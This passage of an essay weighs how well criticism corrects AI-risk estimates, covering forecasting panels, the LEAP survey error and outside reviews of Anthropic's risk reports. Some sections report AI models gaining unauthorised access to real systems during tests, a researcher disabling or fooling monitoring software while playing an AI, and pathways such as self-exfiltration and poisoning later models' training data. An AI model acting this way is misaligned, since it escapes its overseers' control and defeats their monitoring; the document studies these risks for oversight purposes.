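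Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides did not understand each other. They found moderate evidence against this, because each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately at the end. However, one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned case left out the concerned group's first argument, that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. This is nearly the reverse of the sceptics' own main argument, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, so the two sides may have understood each other least on this point.

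The second explanation was that the participants expected different things to happen in the next few years. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates, and tested the most promising. One of the best asked whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so this question accounted for very little of their disagreement.

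Expectations about the more distant future explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, the sceptics' estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The figures for 2100 alone would not have shown how worried the sceptics were.

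Finally, the groups trusted different kinds of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals when humans arrived. This difference is a problem for Longino's condition of shared standards. If one side thinks a chain of plausible steps is good evidence and the other thinks such chains are usually wrong, an objection that seems decisive to the first will barely persuade the second.

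### Did the argument fail?

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a familiar result in decision theory, Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people must have identical estimates if they start from the same prior beliefs, know one another's present estimates, and know that the others are rational. After eight weeks the participants knew one another's estimates very well and still disagreed, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions was false. The paper describes the assumption of identical priors as doubtful.

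Sensible people with different priors can stay far apart even when they agree about the evidence. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned participant at 25% see evidence that both consider ten times as likely if an AI catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptic should move to about 1% and the concerned participant to about 77%. Both have responded correctly, and the gap has grown from 25 percentage points to 76, although the ratio between their estimates has fallen from 250 to about 78. To bring the sceptic up to 25%, the evidence would have to be about 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and few arguments are that strong.

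Karger and colleagues prefer a less flattering explanation of the XPT. They think the lack of movement in the forecasts would be puzzling if people were methodically weighing clues, but less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs and worried less about embarrassment because nobody would check the answer for decades. As evidence, they note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding is weak evidence, since someone who sincerely expects trouble later in the century would make the same forecasts. The second is better evidence because other people's opinions could be checked, and the believers misjudged them.

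One reader of the Institute's summary thought the failure counted mainly against the concerned side. The reader argued that if a long and complicated argument can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it isn't strong enough to override the general rule that such arguments about the future are usually wrong. This is partly persuasive, especially as the sceptics spent far more hours on the project. But their record comes from questions that resolve within about two years. On the XPT's short-run questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

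It would also be unfair to expect argument to change most experts' beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in these collaborations, often running studies together to test their theories. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. People arguing about 2100 can't test their claims with a joint experiment, so they are unlikely to change their minds more often than these scholars did.

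Argument, then, mostly failed to correct the estimates. It did much better at identifying where the two sides disagree, and a government can use that. A dispute about whether AI will become dangerous in 2045 or 2450 calls for different research from one about whether it will ever be dangerous. But eight weeks of criticism does not by itself make either the 0.12% or the 20% more objective. Neither side was persuaded to give up its figure, and each still rejects the other's.

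### Looking for questions that would change minds

People who can't agree on a probability may still be able to say in advance what events would change their estimates. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to identify such events systematically. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would change it a lot. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates of the risk.

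The researchers scored each question by its "value of information", which takes both the probability and the size of the change into account. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%. One event would raise this to 50%, but has only a 1% chance of happening. Another would raise it to 20% and has a 30% chance. On average, the first adds 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 percentage points and the second adds 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the less dramatic question is the more useful one to watch. (If the event doesn't happen, the estimate falls a little, by an amount that balances the possible rise.)

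The researchers compared 13 interview questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, and a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2.5% of the time. For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but this result was not statistically significant.

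A score nine times higher can still be low. The researchers also expressed each score as a percentage of the value of being told whether AI will cause extinction. The best interview question scored 6.3%, and the best platform question 0.28%. The top question asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response. A yes would understandably worry people, but it would come rather late to act on. The runner-up, which is more useful as a warning, asked whether, by 2030, AI systems will do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of its voters out of a national election.

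Eight people is a tiny sample, and they made many of their judgements quickly. All of them were relatively sceptical of AI risk, so the "nine times" figure describes what would change sceptics' minds. The experts put more weight on whether researchers had aligned advanced AI, meaning made it pursue the goals its developers intend. No one knows yet whether forecasters will change their minds as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues want to check this when the questions start to resolve in 2030.

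The study involved little debate, so it doesn't directly help to meet Longino's first condition, but it does help with shared standards and responsiveness. If an expert writes down today that a certain event would double their estimate, critics can hold them to it if the event happens. This has a limit, because a coherent sceptic can't expect to be persuaded. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 1% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 10%. If they thought it more likely, their estimate should already be above 0.1%.

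### A correction that worked

The clearest success of criticism was in correcting how researchers reported an estimate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented the first results from the panel, known as LEAP, on 10 November 2025. LEAP had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

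But LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The answer is a predicted share of votes rather than the probability of either scenario, and experts with very different beliefs can give the same answer.

Imagine that 100 panellists will vote, and take three experts.

| Expert's belief | Predicted votes for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" comes first |
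|---|---|---|
| Progress will certainly be mixed, and the votes will split 23 rapid, 49 moderate, 28 slow | 23 | 0% |
| There is a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that all 100 choose "rapid", and otherwise nobody will | 23 on average | 23% |
| Progress will certainly be fast, and the votes will split 40 rapid, 30 moderate, 30 slow | 40 | 100% |

The first two give the same answer but disagree about the chance that the rapid scenario will be the best match. The third is sure that it will be, yet answers only 40%. The average predicted share equals the chance that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will vote for "rapid". That chance concerns future opinions, but most readers would have taken the 23% as a forecast about AI.

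Within days, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum criticised the question, first pointing out that the report had dropped the words "best matching". One of the report's authors agreed to restore them but defended calling the results probabilities. Nobody can settle objectively which scenario a messy world most resembles, so LEAP planned to have its panel vote, which made it possible to reward accurate answers. Voting is a reasonable way to settle the question, but it doesn't turn a share of votes into a probability.

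On 20 November the reader raised the problem of vote shares. They tried several times to explain it, without success, then passed the argument to titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, hoping that titotal's reputation and knowledge of mathematics would be more convincing. By 2 December the Institute had rewritten both the report and its public summary to say that the average expert thought 23% of LEAP panellists would choose the rapid scenario. A few days later, titotal published a full account of the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

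The episode meets three of Longino's conditions well. The critics had a public place to object, and the authors answered them there. Both sides accepted the same mathematics, so the dispute had a right answer. The authors changed the text less than two weeks after the problem was first mentioned. The episode meets the fourth condition, equality of intellectual authority, less well. The argument seems to have carried more weight when titotal, a respected blogger, made it than when an ordinary reader did, though it was equally valid both times. titotal may also have explained it better.

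The same reader's main complaint had less effect. They thought that even the "slow" scenario described very rapid progress, and that the lack of a slower option would push respondents' answers upwards. The author replied that panellists could choose the slow scenario as the best match even if they expected less progress, that some panellists thought it had already arrived, and that LEAP was running its own tests of framing. Mathematics could not settle that dispute, and the wording of the scenarios did not change. Criticism works best on mistakes that both sides can recognise once someone points them out, such as a misreported percentage. An estimated 3% chance of extinction could be far too high or too low without both sides being able to recognise the error.

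### How could panels argue better?

Wider membership would help most where everyone on a panel shares an assumption. Organisers usually try to widen a panel by mixing professions, but this may not be enough. In LEAP's first three waves, computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts, although individuals disagreed widely. Organisers should therefore also recruit people for their differing views, as the adversarial collaboration did, and should not leave the choice of one side to a funder's contacts. They could pay busy experts enough to stay to the end, since a panel that loses half its experts no longer has the membership its organisers chose.

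The Institute has suggested that future collaborations might use smaller groups of people who work well together, and have them meet in person. One XPT participant also suggested smaller teams, of perhaps three to five people. These changes would probably lead to better conversations, but people who get on well may already think alike. Running several small groups, with different opponents in each, would allow both good conversation and a range of views.

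Panels should also record why people change their estimates. Without the participants' explanations, readers would have assumed that eight weeks of good argument lowered the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 20%. The record should give the old figure, the new one, and the argument or event that made the difference. It should include good objections that changed nothing, with the expert's reply, because readers can't judge responsiveness from the changes alone. Organisers could also ask a similar group to make the same forecasts at the same times without any debate. If both groups' estimates change equally, the change came from news rather than debate.

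LEAP is well placed to ask panellists why they revised their estimates. In its June 2026 wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel returned for the first time to a question from its first survey, about AI's impact on society by 2040. If panellists explained each revision, readers could see which developments had changed their estimates and whether the same developments had changed the sceptics' estimates.

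The last improvement takes little work. A panel can publish a short list of specific disagreements alongside its estimates, with each side's position and what both sides would accept as evidence. For the two small groups that estimated malware development, the first entry would be whether ordinary criminals can use a language model well enough to benefit from it. An average of the two groups' estimates would not have revealed this question. Researchers could test it by giving people with modest technical skills a harmless version of the task.

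## Can outsiders check the threat models that AI companies use?

A company that rates the risk of its own AI model has a product to sell, and a high rating may force it to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards. Most of the forecasters who argued about extinction had no product to sell. Outside criticism therefore matters more for a company's estimate than for an ordinary panel's, but it is also harder to provide, because the company holds most of the evidence and decides who may see it.

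### What the companies publish

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the best test case because it publishes its reasoning and has let outsiders publish criticism of that reasoning. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The first *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February and rated four threat models.

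| Threat model | What could happen | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model tampers with the systems or decisions of the organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or leads to dangerous AI | Very low |
| Known kinds of weapon | People with limited resources obtain chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
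| New kinds of weapon | Better-resourced groups create weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In a correction dated 25 June, Anthropic (2026) changed its rating of two new models' alignment risk from "low" to "very low" in the summary of their system card (the document that accompanies a release), to match a later section. Readers could see that the two sections disagreed but had little chance of working out which was right. The summary attaches no numbers to these words, so one reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000, and both could agree with the rating.

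In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also said it was less confident about its strongest internal model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Meanwhile, OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. From this, outsiders could learn how OpenAI had acted on its uncertainty, but not how large the uncertainty was.

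Google and OpenAI have also let outsiders examine some of their private evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would turn against the company's interests. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR then wrote a private report for each company. According to METR (2026), the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over it. METR also states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This helps readers who can't see the redacted evidence judge how much they are missing.

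### What a reviewer found

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the second threat model in the table. Anthropic had argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers. The model did too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

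METR received a private document with the survey questions, an account of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, an internal review and some results from the company's monitoring for faster progress. It could also use material from an earlier review. For that review, Anthropic had shown METR five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

The most important survey question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would therefore have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 employees had put it at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported truthfully that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR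 recommends adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's framing may also have nudged employees towards reassuring answers. Anthropic told them at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed a higher safety level, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 nevertheless gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been forecasting something else or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, although it had read only summaries of these conversations. But Anthropic rechecked only the alarming answers, so it would have missed any misunderstandings behind the eleven reassuring ones.

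METR also objected to the threat model. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not *fully* automate research, but METR argued that progress could still accelerate enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction. Anthropic's own policy counted a doubling in the pace of AI progress as crossing the threshold, so METR was holding the company to its own standard.

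METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field. It thought Anthropic's published evidence was inadequate to establish the same conclusion. Someone who read only METR's verdict would have missed this criticism of Anthropic's argument.

Anthropic's response was limited. METR expected the company to clarify that one of the five employees had never directly given the answer Anthropic counted, and to add the word "modest" to the report's description of the software improvements. METR therefore wrote a second version of its review without these two objections, though METR (2026) recommends the original. The more serious objections, about the 50% option and about acceleration without full automation, remained in both versions. By August, Anthropic was at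 least addressing acceleration directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It is unclear whether METR's review prompted this.

The review took nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May. By then Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which METR's conclusions do not apply.

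Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, which is to its credit given how critical the review is. But when a company can veto reviews, readers can't know whether the published ones are typical. METR wants future agreements to allow only the redaction of sensitive information. In the July version of its policy, Anthropic promises that reviewers it appoints under the policy may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how it handled the review.

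### What a reviewer can't find

METR could check only what Anthropic knew and passed on, and Anthropic did not know about one serious gap in its safeguards. Anthropic's filters are supposed to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs that might have revealed the problem.

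Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety tests, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. However, the February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk that its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", and now thinks it more likely that other problems of this kind exist.

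METR did not review the chapters on weapons. A reviewer of those chapters would probably not have found the faulty setting, but could have asked who had access to a model without filters. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a more general version of this objection. The August report lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as copying itself out of the company or poisoning the training data of later models, and Anthropic argues that the risk from them is low. thezvi considers the list useful but doesn't accept that ruling out these eight rules out everything else. Anthropic prepared its defences with the eight pathways in mind, so they are a poor guide to how it would cope with one it hadn't expected.

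thezvi is also sceptical of Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It explains that the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards and reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. According to thezvi, Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review old tests. Monitoring a test that runs elsewhere is different from monitoring a model at work inside the company, but the episode does weaken the argument that somebody would have noticed.

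Anthropic also gave its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented or concealed anything. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. One was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, among the most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have published a less specific account. This check is worth repeating because few human outsiders will ever get so much access. But it shouldn't count as an independent review, because Anthropic trained the reviewer and the report is partly about whether such models can be relied on.

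### When is secrecy justified?

Anthropic (2025) said it redacted parts of an earlier pilot report because some passages would directly increase the risk of misuse and others were commercially sensitive without enough public benefit to justify publishing them. Its current policy adds legal obligations and personal privacy as reasons. Under that policy, Anthropic also commits to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to explain it briefly. The table of contents of the February report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers don't know its subject.

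Security is a strong reason to withhold some material. A biological threat model might identify the hardest step in making a weapon and the kind of AI help that makes it easier, which would be very useful to a terrorist group. Commercial secrecy is harder to defend, because outsiders can't tell whether a company is withholding a trade secret or an embarrassing fact.

Much of what METR criticised is not sensitive for either security or commercial reasons. The wording of a staff questionnaire, for example, would not help an attacker and would give a competitor very little. A critic needed that wording more than anything else in the file, because someone told only that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold could not know that "below 50%" was the lowest answer available.

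Participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public gets general findings and trusted technical bodies get the detailed scenarios and numbers. Each body's access would depend on its security clearance or legal mandate. The tiers for the toy ransomware model might look like this:

| Reader | Would receive | Could check |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The list of steps, and whether AI makes each one easier | Whether the model leaves out a step |
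| Outside reviewers | The probabilities, the ranges and the experts' reasons | Whether the evidence supports the numbers |
| Security agencies | The specific techniques that AI makes easier | Whether defences against them exist |

The participants thought the structure of a model is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. The toy model partly supports this. A reader who saw only its steps could have pointed out that it ignores backups, but could not have worked out how much its result depends on the three chances. The public therefore has to rely on the reviewers for checks that need the numbers, and the reviewers should say publicly whether anything they saw in private would change the conclusions.

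Companies also have a reason to keep quiet because disclosure gets them into trouble. After Anthropic reported its three incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, sent it a follow-up letter listing questions it had not fully answered. One was whether the company could now confirm that its review of 141,006 test runs had found every such incident. The questions are fair, but a company that had never reviewed its old tests would have had nothing to report and would have received no letter.

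Workshop participants suggested safe-harbour rules, which would limit the legal consequences of revealing a danger in good faith before a fix is ready. They also cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs as a neutral third party because airlines hesitated to share data directly with their regulator. A safe harbour should probably protect the act of reporting but leave the company liable for any negligence that caused the problem. Otherwise a company could avoid liability for its negligence by reporting it.

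### Who counts as independent?

The workshop's clearest advice on auditing was that the same organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. A consultancy that helped build a company's ransomware risk model would be auditing its own work, and might lose its next contract if the audit was harsh. Some participants wanted developers to produce the basic risk model and outside evaluators to challenge or extend it with their own information. Touzet and colleagues sketch a similar system in which regulators would also compare the audited results with a level of risk fixed in advance.

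Anthropic's policy bars organisations and individuals from acting as reviewers if they have a financial stake in the company, and individuals if they have a close personal relationship with someone who works there. It also excludes, for example, teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies". Because of the word "entirely", an evaluator that earned 80% of its income from AI companies would pass this part of the test and still have good reason to keep them happy. Anthropic also chooses its own reviewers, subject to approval by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps to appoint its board. Jackson and colleagues suggest studying random assignment instead. If companies could not pick their reviewers, reviewers would risk less by criticising them.

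However, a strict independence rule could disqualify auditors who have learned about a company by working inside it. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Playing the part of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR adds that Anthropic would have caught the plan almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find it very hard to do the same. An outsider with only published documents could not have discovered either fact. But helping a company find weaknesses in its monitoring is arguably a service, so the workshop's rule might prevent METR from auditing what Anthropic later claims about that monitoring. The simplest solution is to have one organisation do the close work and another judge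 the risk report.

A company can also avoid the issue by not commissioning a review. Anthropic must commission one only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar", and Anthropic's own officers and trustees decide whether both conditions hold. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review at any time (Anthropic, 2026), but thezvi and The Next Web point out that it did not request one for the August report.

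### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The summary must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require an outside audit. Developers may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

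Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories give the regulator, the European AI Office, a report on each model that explains why they consider its risks acceptable. They publish only a summary, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code also generally expects independent evaluators to test the model, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none.

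These rules amount to a simple form of tiered disclosure, but neither set makes a company answer outside critics. A company could therefore publish everything the law requires, ignore every objection, and so fail Longino's condition that criticism must be able to change the result.

### Who is missing from the discussion?

The people who currently discuss AI threat models, such as the workshop's specialists, mostly resemble the people who write them. They can find a missing step or a badly worded question, but are less likely to ask whether the models cover the right threats.

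In a 2023 statement, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that talk of hypothetical AI catastrophes distracts from harm that companies already do, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West make a related complaint, that companies have taken over decisions about acceptable risk. The contractor platforms show how much the choice of threat model matters. In the August report, the 50,000 contractors appear as people who might misuse a model. A critic like Gebru would also want to know how much the vendors paid them and what material they had to read. The answers would change a reader's idea of which risks the company takes seriously, though not the probability of a biological attack.

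Cyberattacks are missing from Anthropic's main threat models as well. thezvi finds this odd, but acknowledges the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own. The owner of a small firm that loses its files to ransomware is affected by AI risk, but the Risk Reports have no chapter on this. Such owners could also tell modellers things that a panel of specialists has to guess, such as how often firms test their backups or how long they can stay closed before they have to pay a ransom.

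Workshop participants expected broader participation to increase legitimacy but make agreement harder and give interested parties more opportunities to apply pressure. A small expert body would work faster but might struggle to win trust. It makes sense to leave technical questions, such as whether a language model can help design a virus, to specialists, but Touzet and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to democratic deliberation.

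### Would a climate panel work for AI?

Someone also has to compare the models that different teams produce. Workshop participants saw the appeal of a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which draws on many independently developed models to present an overall assessment. But they thought its need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates, and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of the models' projections. They expected a similar body for AI to face pressure from companies and governments that want the risks to look small.

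The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, avoids part of this problem. About thirty countries nominate members of its advisory panel, but the experts who write the report decide its contents. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which gives them more chances to weaken the text but also makes it harder for them to disown it later.

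Climate centres around the world run separate models on the same scenarios, so the IPCC's authors can see where the results differ and why. Bengio's AI report also has fewer models to compare, because few teams have built quantified models of AI risk, and companies keep parts of theirs private. The report therefore reviews the research on each risk without combining rival models into an estimate.

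If more models become available, a synthesis body should publish their results side by side, as panels should. Otherwise, if three teams put the chance of some harm at 1%, 5% and 20%, a body that needs unanimity might report only "at least 1%", which is accurate but nearly useless.

### Access, replies and dissent

Reviewers need to see the original evidence early enough for their review to affect the decision. For the survey, that would have meant reading the follow-up messages to the five employees rather than a summary of them. In its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days and says it hopes that reviews will eventually be complete before the board and the Trust consider a report. Since METR needed nine weeks for one section, a company that wants a thorough review will have to start it much sooner or accept a later release.

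Companies should also publish their replies. They currently tend to publish corrections instead. Three days after releasing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system rather than the whole system. The list of changes is helpful, but it doesn't show who raised the problem or which other objections Anthropic considered and rejected. In a published reply to METR, Anthropic could have explained why it thought a survey whose lowest answer was "below 50%" was good enough, or promised to change the survey. Readers could then have judged the reply.

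Employees know more than other critics and risk more by speaking up. Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them, accept anonymous complaints, protect those who complain from retaliation, and not use contracts to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. These are good rules, but the company can rewrite them, and it issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Legal protection is more durable. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

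Risk reports could include dissents from staff who disagree with a rating, which is a milder measure than a whistleblower law. The Next Web reports that senior people at Anthropic argued on both sides of the decision to raise the misalignment rating in August, which outsiders learned only because the model's review of the draft mentioned it. Appeal courts publish signed dissenting opinions, with reasons, next to the judgment. Dissents in a risk report could also give reasons, anonymously if necessary, so that outside critics would know which of the company's arguments its own experts found weakest.

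## Is agreement among experts evidence that they are right?

Published dissents would show outsiders where experts disagree, but when experts agree, outsiders have to decide how strong that agreement is as evidence. The University of Queensland (2026), which helped to run the Delphi study of 272 experts, announced in June that the experts considered 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. The number of experts makes this seem like strong evidence.

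How strongly agreement among experts suggests that they are right depends on how likely they would be to agree if they were wrong. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to call a risk serious when it is serious as when it isn't. If three such experts study a risk separately and all call it serious, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is serious by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If all three repeat the conclusion of a single report that is no more reliable than one expert, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 2. Someone who sees only the three answers can't tell these cases apart.

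### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

Most panels fall somewhere between the two cases. Take an expert's error to be the distance between their estimate and the one that the best use of all existing evidence would give. The correlation between two experts' errors, r, is 0 if one error tells you nothing about the other and 1 if they always err together. If n judgements have errors of equal variance (a measure of their typical size) and each pair has correlation r, they carry the weight of

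n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judgements. With r = 0.3, 272 experts count as about 3.3.

Each expert's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is their own. With r = 0.3, the shared part makes up 30% of the variance. Averaging 272 answers divides the other 70% by 272, which leaves almost nothing, but the shared 30% stays the same. The average therefore has about 0.303 times the variance of a single answer, the same as an average of about 3.3 independent experts.

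The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation for AI risk. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Correlation | 5 experts | 34 experts | 272 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 34 | 272 | None |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.9 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from 34 experts to 272 adds almost nothing. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 makes a panel of 34 equivalent to more than twice as many independent experts. A large panel is still better than one expert, because it is equivalent to about 3.3 independent experts, which cuts the typical error by about 45%. But the formula only compares a panel with a single member. If single experts are very bad at estimating the chance of a catastrophe, the panel may be bad at it too.

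The spread of experts' answers doesn't show how correlated their errors are, because a shared error shifts all the answers together. For a given size of error, the more of it experts share, the more closely they agree.

### Why do experts make the same mistakes?

Experts who read the same work can repeat its errors, and relatively few people write about AI risk. Malcolm Murray worked on both SaferAI's cyber models and the workshop paper, and he also co-wrote the Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which has nearly 190 authors. If all three works agreed, they would not count as three independent sources.

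Colleagues also discuss the same papers and may stand to benefit from the same answer. Many of the Delphi study's authors sat on its panel. Five authors list the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as an affiliation, and four list AI Standards Lab. Of the 227 panellists who gave their type of employer, only nine worked at a frontier AI company.

How the experts were selected probably matters more. The Delphi team defined experts as people with substantial knowledge or experience of harms from AI, and 269 of the 272 panellists had worked on AI risk for at least two years. People who think the harms are exaggerated are less likely to spend years working on them. The team recruited through its own database, nominations by other participants, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. It invited 826 people through the database and nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed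 the survey. It couldn't track response rates for the other two channels. Panellists also chose which risks to rate, according to their expertise. The team acknowledges that letting people choose whether to take part and which risks to rate may have favoured those who were especially concerned.

This effect can be strong. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 experts, 200 of whom are very worried about AI. A quarter of the worried experts reply, but only one in sixteen of the others do. The organisers receive 50 replies from each group and report that half of experts are very worried, when the true figure is 20%. Inviting 10,000 experts would produce the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error.

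Finally, experts influence one another during the study. The Delphi panel gave its first answers in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. Between rounds, panellists saw histograms of the group's answers, one another's comments, and summaries written by a language model. The form already contained each person's earlier answers. One summary, of 12 comments on AI systems that pursue their own goals, began with the experts who expected substantial to severe harm and put the sceptics near the end. The summary may be fair, but everyone who relied on it received the same emphasis. Such feedback can make a panel more accurate by correcting individual misunderstandings, while also making the remaining errors more alike.

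### What does the Delphi average hide?

These are the five risks the panel rated most severe, assuming organisations and governments take no additional measures against them. The last column is calculated from the two before it and the number of experts, so it is approximate.

| Risk | Experts in this area | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
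| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 27 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 20 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 29 points |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 29 points |
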